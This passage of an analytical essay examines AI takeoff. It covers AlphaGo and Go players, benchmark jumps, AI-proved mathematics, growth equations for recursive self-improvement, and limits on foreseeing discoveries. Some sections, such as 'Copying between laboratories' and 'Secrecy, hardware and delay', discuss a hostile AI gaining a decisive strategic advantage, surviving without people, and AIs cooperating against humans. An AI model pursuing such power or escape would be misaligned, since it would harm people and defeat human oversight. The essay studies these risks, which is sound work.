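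Brundage also disputed the claim that nobody had predicted AlphaGo's success. The designer of one rival program had expected a win over top professionals to take another ten years. But in 2011 another programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by about one year. Brundage guessed that AlphaGo arrived perhaps a few years early, and that even this gap might disappear after adjusting for hardware, data and staff.

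But he published his essay the day before the match with Lee, so it doesn't cover the program's later gains. Over the next nineteen months, the program's ratings rose by about another 1,400 points while it moved to much less hardware, so better methods must account for most of the increase. Silver and colleagues attributed about 600 points to a newer type of network and about 600 more to merging two networks into one.

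Progress in chess was smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best programs' ratings rose in roughly a straight line, and that the largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. AlphaZero's score of 28 wins and 72 draws corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points over its opponent, although some readers responding to a similar argument by a writer at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, said AlphaZero had ended the steady progress. Draws compress chess ratings, so the 100 points may understate the gain. In shogi, AlphaZero's 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses correspond to a lead of about 400 points.

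The same algorithm therefore made a modest difference in chess, where programs had been superhuman for twenty years, and a larger one in shogi, where they had only recently beaten human champions. The size of a jump depends on both the new method and how good the alternatives are. For AGI, the alternatives would be the AI systems people had when the algorithm was discovered.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

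Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge, and for components from many specialised companies, to keep any one system from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and a single laboratory built it with a simple design. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than professionals, although no program was redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had thought that such speed would probably require self-improvement, and he admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo.

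Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computers already sort lists better than any person, and he saw self-play as another such tool. His claim was about the whole range of work in an economy, which software handles with complicated combinations of tools. Single products often improve in lumps, but he expected AGI to resemble a nation, which makes thousands of products and grows much more steadily. He asked for a dataset of software projects in which some kind of AI brought unusually large and general gains.

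Hanson is right that we can learn little about an economy from one game. But he could have given the same reply to almost any result in Go, so it is hard to say what he would have counted as evidence. One reader who leaned towards his view did name some, saying that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would be a reason to change sides.

Language models have since provided some of that record, because they do a wide range of work and their basic recipe is short. Yudkowsky later wrote that even he had expected general systems to need more complicated designs. He concluded from this that if scaling alone can bring a system to human level, AI might stay for some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. This conclusion weakens the case for a sudden leap. Hanson's expectation that no one team would get far ahead has held up better, since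 several companies now have models of similar ability.

### Did Go players catch up?

After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later.

Professionals then began to study with such programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues found that human games between 2018 and 2021 had much more inventive openings and better moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and expert players, notes that greater novelty was associated with better decisions.

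The review also cites a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Young players improved considerably more than older ones.

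A natural experiment makes it less likely that players improved for other reasons, such as better coaching. Professionals doing military service in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when an open-source program called Leela Zero became available. Players apparently needed a program they could use to analyze any position, and seeing that better play was possible was not enough. Step 5 is harder to defend if people can get access to such a system.

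Some of the improvement may be memorisation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human Go games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves had slowly been getting closer to the program's, and this sped up sharply from 2017, which suggests that people were copying AI play. A player can copy an opening without knowing why it works, and then won't know how to respond when the opponent does something unexpected.

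Unaided players have not caught up in performance, the first meaning of "uncatchable", and show no sign of doing so. A gain of two percentage points matters to a professional, but the programs still win essentially every game. Under Step 4, however, people may use their tools, and anyone with a good computer and a free program could soon play at a superhuman level. By that standard people caught up within a couple of years, even if the person at the keyboard contributed very little.

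### Teaching grandmasters what the program knows

People can copy an AI's moves without understanding them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues divide knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have, and what only machines have. Their example of machine-only knowledge is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

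Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters.

An experiment of this kind helps show whether people can understand a machine's work, which is the question raised by the second meaning of "uncatchable". A grandmaster who can apply an idea to an unfamiliar position has done more than memorize a move. But if grandmasters learned some of a machine's ideas, that would not show that people could learn all of them.

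Superhuman strength does not mean perfection either, since researchers later found that leading Go programs kept weaknesses that an opponent could learn to exploit.

### Training language models to reason

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without limit. The nearest equivalent in general-purpose AI is training language models to reason at length. OpenAI released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. These models learn from their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, because developers reward the chains of reasoning that end correctly. But they start out as trained language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

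Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, gives a rough measure of the size of this step. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would have risen from GPT-4's 125.8 to about 139.6 by December 2024. That puts o1 2.7 points, or about four months of progress, ahead of the old trend.

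The four-month figure probably understates the step, because GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when it came out, and a high starting point makes later gains look smaller. An average over many tests also hides large gains on a few of them, and reasoning training helped most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Even so, the correction would have to be very large to reach ten years, AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump.

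The change in the index's growth rate may matter more. If the index had kept growing at its old rate after o1, it would have reached about 156 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 167 that month. The 11-point difference equals about seventeen months of progress at the old rate, and it is still growing. A new method can evidently look small when it arrives and matter a lot two years later, much as the transformer did. But Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the preview of o1, so reasoning training can't be the whole cause.

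### A steady index and a steep test

In 2026 the index kept rising at about the same pace, but AI scores on another test, ARC-AGI-3, went from almost zero to high in half a year. The test consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these scores in three publications, *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

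| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at the test's release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each puzzle to the model and manages what it can remember. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. Anyone who compared 30.2% with 99.9% would mistake a change of harness for six weeks of progress. Still, the higher score is real, and a developer who finds a better harness for an existing model can produce a jump without any new learning algorithm.

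The standard scores are also less abrupt than they look. If a score *s* is treated as a success rate, the odds of success are *s*/(1 − *s*). These odds were about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, roughly tripling every month in both periods, which is fast but steady. Any test with a narrow range of difficulty will show little progress while models are well below that range, then a lot as they pass through it. Three scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they could have occurred without a sudden change in the underlying ability.

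A smooth curve in the odds may be little comfort to someone whose job depends on that ability. Precursors existed, as Christiano would expect, but the first system with a respectable score came only six weeks before one that solved most of the test. Yudkowsky's point that a slightly worse version may not come much earlier fits this case fairly well, but Step 3 does not, because the first systems to take the test scored near the bottom.

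### Checking mathematics that people had not managed to prove

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem had been open for nearly 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

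Formalising a proof means translating it into a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. People can trust the check without understanding the proof, but they have to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they care about, since Lean will also accept a valid proof of a different statement.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code, which a computer had checked, did not correspond to the written paper, which mathematicians have been studying. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two separate proofs.

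It is also unclear how far the result was beyond human ability. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

The day Hansen's team published its findings, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with mistakes could be much higher, because specialists can't have read most of the papers closely so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute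 of Technology, expects most to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Reading the 722 manuscripts is slow and sometimes unrewarding. Infobae reports that one mathematician called some of them AI slop, and that another specialist could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A third thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than usual. According to OpenAI, each result took a commercial model about three hours of reasoning on average. If a specialist needed a week to read each manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to read them all.

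People are therefore behind in different ways. They have not matched the performance, at least in speed and volume, but they can understand some of the results with effort. They can't respond in time if a person has to read every result, although Lean removes much of that delay where a formal proof exists. People built Lean before these models appeared, so it is the kind of tool they can use under step 4. Few other fields have anything like it, and no program can confirm that an economic policy or a drug is safe.

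On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns problems like the lamp puzzle that has no known shortcut. Under the hypothesis, the work needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of switches, at some minimum rate. If the disproof is right, then for any such rate there is a faster method, and the limit most experts believed in does not exist. That would make undiscovered algorithms a little more plausible in general, but it would not by itself provide a fast method for puzzles of practical size.

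OpenAI released that proof for experts to examine, along with a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in as little space as possible. The company says its model has also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. That proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

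## Models of how a gap would grow or close

An AI system that can prove new theorems can probably also work on AI. Suppose a newly discovered algorithm puts one system well ahead of every person and every rival. Step 5 of the claim is that people could not then recover by copying the system, using it or restraining it. That depends partly on whether the system's own research would widen the gap faster than anyone could respond.

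### From Good's argument to an equation

The statistician I. J. Good made the feedback argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated Good's conclusion as a question about returns, asking how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to improve itself. According to Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1*, Yudkowsky expected AI to do AI research much better than people because he considered human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so.

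I. J. Good considered how AI would add to research effort, but the research may also get harder. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance includes both effects, and economists' standard model represents each with a number.

Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much developers can achieve with a fixed amount of training compute. If *A* doubles, they need half as much compute for the same result. Let *R* be research effort. Then

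yearly growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate unless effort rises. The top of the fraction corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power and the bottom to recalcitrance.

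Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run as well as to train, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, which gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β).

The return to research is *r* = λ/β. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more to effort than to difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

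With β set to 1, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
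|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 |

No real quantity can become infinite, so at *r* = 1.2 growth would continue until something outside the equation stopped it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and the whole industry that makes chips. It estimates that each could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

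The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. If software improves threefold a year, it doubles in about 230 days. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If this made research ten times faster, the first doubling would take 23 days. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would then take four and a half months at *r* = 1.2 and slightly under two years at *r* = 0.7. People could therefore have very little time to respond even at *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the one before.

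The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If every doubling needed a new training run of at least a month, ten doublings would take at least ten months at any value of *r*, and the series would not converge. Eth and Davidson accept that each generation could take months to train, but they expect better software to shorten the training runs too.

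### When a head start grows

A discovery with a compute multiplier of 100 raises *A* a hundredfold at once. If *A* normally triples each year, that equals log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years of progress. As long as people do the research, better software doesn't give the laboratory more researchers, so the laboratory gains only a head start.

If AI does the research, the head start can grow. In this example, two laboratories have equal numbers of chips, only one has the discovery, and neither copies the other. With β at 1, the leader's software initially grows 100^(*r* − 1) times as fast as its rival's. That is 2.5 times as fast at *r* = 1.2, but only a quarter as fast at *r* = 0.7. The table shows the gap after the time the rival's software would take to double twice at its initial growth rate.

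| *r* | Gap at the start | Gap later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100-fold | About 4,300-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 100-fold | About 41-fold |

The leader stays the same number of months ahead in all three cases, because the rival follows the same curve after a fixed delay. When *r* is above 1, though, each month of lead gives the leader a larger and larger advantage.

This calculation treats the discovery like a hundredfold gain from ordinary research, which would have used up the easy ideas and made the next one 100 times harder to find. But a new method might open up new easy improvements. Effective effort would then rise a hundredfold while the difficulty stayed the same. Even with λ at 0.7 and *r* below 1, research would go about 25 times as fast until the easy improvements ran out. Byrnes expects something like this, so he thinks a sharp takeoff needs no feedback.

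Money can also widen a lead. A company with better AI earns more, so it can buy more chips to improve its AI further. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this is already happening at individual companies. They expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower than feedback through software.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from the years when people did nearly all the work. In the equation, software can grow at a steady rate only if *R*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, and *r* then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces methods for estimating *r*. Ho reports in his essay for Epoch AI that some published estimates for AI software are above 1 and some are below.

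Much of the disagreement is about what counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson count human researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put *r* above 1. But laboratories also bought many more chips for experiments over those years, and some of the progress came from the chips.

Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), use figures that correspond to software improving about 3-fold a year, staff growing 2.3-fold and computing growing 3.7-fold. They give computing a weight of two-thirds in research effort. If AI replaces the staff while the number of chips stays fixed, only the other third of research effort grows. The table shows *r* calculated from these inputs, except that the last column uses Ho's later best guess that software improves tenfold a year.

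| What counts as research effort | *r* if software improves 3-fold a year | *r* if it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff and chips, both growing | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Staff and chips, with chips fixed from now on | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The tenfold figure includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and Ho isn't sure that software improved that fast before the recent rise of reasoning training, so the last column may be too high. All these numbers also come from research on current methods. A discovery like the one in step 1 could change both exponents, so *r* is a better guide to language models improving themselves than to what would follow a breakthrough.

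### Do chips limit the research?

On these figures, chips matter more than the rate of software progress, because the bottom row stays below 1 in both columns. If researchers have a weight of one-third, ten times as many produce only 2.2 times as much research, and a thousand times as many produce ten times as much. Researchers do seem to need a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

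Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. If the computing power needed per experiment fell in proportion to *A*, the figures in the bottom row of the table would rise to match those in the middle row. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. If researchers have to test an idea with the largest training run their chips allow, better software won't let them run more tests.

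Nobody has measured how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu was inconclusive, and suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Training compute could be another limit, because many past software gains depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. In theirs, it is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect unless training compute also increases.

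Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely for this reason, though he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. He points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so better data might overcome the limit. Forethought adds that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If one began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might lead to the discovery of many methods that are unavailable at 10^27 FLOP.

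### How much of AI research does AI do?

The feedback is strongest once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that AI companies published in 2026 on their progress toward that point. In Anthropic's April report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also said its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. When the company compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

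These figures are less dramatic than they look. OpenAI's share rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less, and if it started at 0.01%, it reached only 1%. Lines of code measure volume, and a better programmer may write fewer of them. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gain from AI at between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, but a METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

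They use it anyway to test whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal improvement in software does the same. If *r* is about 1, as they also assume, each extra point must raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when measured gains from AI were close to zero. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% a point, and the gain would have to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. METR's survey range, spread over the same 16 points, would give only 2% to 4% a point.

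Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. Using Ho's figure of tenfold yearly progress instead of threefold roughly doubles *r* and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that the staff survey implies. The calculation is more useful for identifying what the companies should measure than for deciding whether an explosion has begun.

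A real acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become excellent at tasks that a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster, without getting much better at choosing research questions. Some of those tasks, such as keeping chips busy, also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part limits overall progress.

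In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without doing it much faster than people do.

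### Copying between laboratories

The calculation with two laboratories assumed that neither copied the other. In practice, methods spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning ability was similar to that of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and fully released it less than two months earlier. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

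Ho finds this less surprising if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek trained its models partly on the output of stronger ones. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs software to improve tenfold to reach the leader's present level. Ho's estimates suggest that this takes a year at his best guess, with an 80% range of seven months to 3.3 years. If developers of open-weight models are that short of compute, they should trail by about a year, and by less when a method spreads as fast as reasoning training did.

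But a four-month lag could matter far more during a takeoff. At threefold yearly progress, software improves 1.4-fold in four months. If it doubled every 23 days, it would improve about 39-fold in that time. Rivals who copied as fast as DeepSeek did could still be far behind when it mattered, so R1 is weak evidence against a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, but they expect feedback through the whole chip industry to spread power more widely because that industry covers many countries.

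Byrnes thinks a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to avoid. He uses "free energy" to mean opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as unprotected computers or profitable businesses that nobody has started. Christiano suggested that AI systems working for people could use up these opportunities first, leaving less for a hostile system. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities that its predecessors could not see. He argues that even if AI reached superintelligence in three or five stages, at least one stage would be a large enough leap to overpower everything before it.

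This argument is convincing for three stages but weaker for many. If the whole climb multiplied ability a millionfold, for example, three equal stages would each be a 100-fold gain, five would be about 16-fold, and twenty would be 2-fold. A system twice as able as its rivals may not be able to overpower them if they are already defending themselves. Byrnes accepts that a gradual enough climb would change his conclusion, but he finds one that gradual implausible. Whether he is right depends on how fast the new method improves compared with how fast others can adopt each version.

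### Does copying help people?

Fast copying narrows one laboratory's lead over another, but not AI's lead over people. When a rival copies a superhuman system, a second laboratory has one, and people think no better than before. Copying may even widen AI's lead, because more researchers and chips go into improving the same method.

A low *r* doesn't close this gap either. At *r* = 0.7, *A* still rises, though more slowly each time, while the human brain stays the same. Slower growth gives people more time to adapt, but they could catch up only if AI reached a ceiling, they found a way to improve their own thinking, or they had tools that gave them most of the benefit. Go players got such a tool when Leela Zero became available.

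Copying can help people indirectly by keeping any one company or government from holding all the power. People could also use one system to check another's work or to defend against it. But this only works if at least some of the systems do what people want. If a flaw in the method makes every copy pursue the wrong goals, spreading the copies among many owners doesn't make people safer. It also matters whether the systems would cooperate against people.

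### Secrecy, hardware and delay

A laboratory that keeps its discovery secret can preserve its lead and use the time to test the system before making it more capable. Byrnes thinks a group could deliberately slow down only if it were far ahead and had excellent secrecy, and even then he expects it to gain months at best. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, which is consistent with his estimate, because a longer pause would have used up the lead.

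Secrecy also keeps outsiders from studying the risks or preparing defences, and it raises the chance that one group ends up with a decisive strategic advantage. Publishing the method would let many more people work on it, and Byrnes expects takeoff to become much sharper once that happens. A joint pause would avoid the race, but each laboratory would need to know that the others had stopped.

Checking on rivals is much easier if the method needs a lot of hardware. Large data centres are visible, use a great deal of electricity and need permission to be built. At least 20 American data-centre projects ended in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Governments could slow a method that depended on such sites.

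One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the limit in about 4.2 years. A discovery that cut the compute needed a hundredfold would bring it under the limit at once. The proposal would therefore also ban some research into algorithms, though it describes such bans as controversial and normally a bad idea. Byrnes estimates that brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. If he is right, the cap would not restrict the most dangerous method. He also thinks governments have little hope of regulating researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

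Dependence on people might still restrain an AI after training. A hostile AI that eliminated the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon destroy itself. Byrnes instead expects AI to be able to survive without people almost as soon as AGI exists. He thinks the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and speed, and that these could rebuild whatever industry they needed. This again depends on his low estimate of hardware needs. If each AI needed a thousand times as much hardware, the same chips would run only hundreds of thousands of them, and the AIs would probably depend for much longer on people to make more chips.

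## Can an undiscovered improvement be foreseen?

Models of takeoff need a figure for how good the new method is, but nobody can measure a method that hasn't been found. Some philosophers argue that the problem goes deeper than missing data, because anyone who could accurately describe a future discovery would already have made it. If they are right, both alarming and reassuring forecasts about an undiscovered algorithm may be guesswork.

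### Popper's proof

The philosopher Karl Popper aimed this argument at historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict what comes next. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that the book had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but that he had since refuted it on strictly logical grounds. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines his proof.

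1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

Popper defended the second premise by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If it did, it would already have those results. For example, a mathematician who can write out today the proof she expects to discover tomorrow has already discovered it.

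This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but much less convincing about other things a forecaster might want to know. In 1990 nobody could have named the trillionth decimal digit of π without calculating it, but anyone who followed the growth of computing power could have predicted that somebody would calculate it within a couple of decades. A team in Tokyo did so in 2002. Popper himself accepted that some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

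The digit was an easy case, because mathematicians knew that it existed and roughly how much work it would take to compute. Nobody knows either of these things about a better algorithm for general intelligence.

### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch, who follows Popper, discussed the problem of foreseeing discoveries with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly concluded that people would burn less coal and that carbon dioxide would not build up. They would not have foreseen the environmental movement that later turned many people against nuclear power.

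Deutsch accepts some forecasts. He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars unless people learn how to move the planet and decide to do so.

Prophecies can be alarming as well as hopeful. Berry (2011), reviewing Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, retells the story of a friend of Deutsch's who worried in the 1970s that society would split into people who could afford colour television and people who could not. The friend expected this because the screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red. Engineers later developed other displays, including liquid crystal ones.

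Deutsch goes further in a sentence quoted on noah's notes, a personal website, where he writes that if new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can give even its probability. He told Walker that, for the same reason, people should not use estimates like the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Deutsch accepts probabilities for asteroids from the asteroid belt, whose motion astronomers can explain, but not for asteroids from unknown places.

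One of Deutsch's own examples suggests that this rule is too strict. He praises the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which argued from the weaknesses of the Soviet system that it would collapse at about that time. Deutsch says the prediction was only five years off, though the country did not formally dissolve until 1991. New political ideas surely affected the outcome, yet an explanation still supported a roughly correct date. One success could be luck, but it is hard to praise this forecast and also hold that no such forecast can be reasonable.

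Deutsch's distinction is still useful for sorting claims about AI. Walker asked him about a passage in his book that seemed to say people would achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put it that way, it was a prophecy and a mistake. He was willing to defend the weaker claim that nothing in present biology requires people to die of old age. Likewise, one can reasonably say that no known law forbids a much better learning algorithm, but a claim that one will arrive by 2035 needs an explanation of why it should come by then.

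A claim that no such algorithm exists needs an explanation too. Deutsch, who appeals to universality, and Pinker, who is sceptical about superintelligence, try to explain why, and people have to judge their arguments on the merits. The fact that discoveries are hard to predict doesn't support either argument.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge encountered the problem when he tried to sell a story about a human with amplified intelligence. He recalls, in a passage quoted by Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, that the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

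In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He thought the event that set off the change would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting a few settings. Yet he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady improvement of hardware, which he could project without knowing what the new minds would think.

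Hanson criticised the idea of a wall blocking foresight in 1998. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already have several sciences of mind. He pointed out that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and that groups of people understand things no single member does. He compared the limit on foresight to a fog that thickens with distance rather than a wall. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

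Bostrom made a related objection the same year. If nobody could know anything about what follows, nobody would have a reason to try to influence it, since every action would be as likely to help as to harm.

Vinge admitted in his response that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong version of his claim, but thought it was easier to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less understandable than earlier progress. He even suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

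He also thought that if programmers began to get results from very powerful hardware with unpredictable, biological methods, superhuman intelligence was probably on its way, and that this might be clear in ten or fifteen years. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network's win in an image-labelling contest started the deep-learning boom. He had identified the general direction without knowing how anyone would get there, which is a point in Hanson's favour.

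Hanson's example of quantum computers is less helpful here. Physicists could study those machines before anyone built a useful one because they already had the equations that govern them. Nobody has equations for the missing learning algorithm, so it is much harder to study in advance.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

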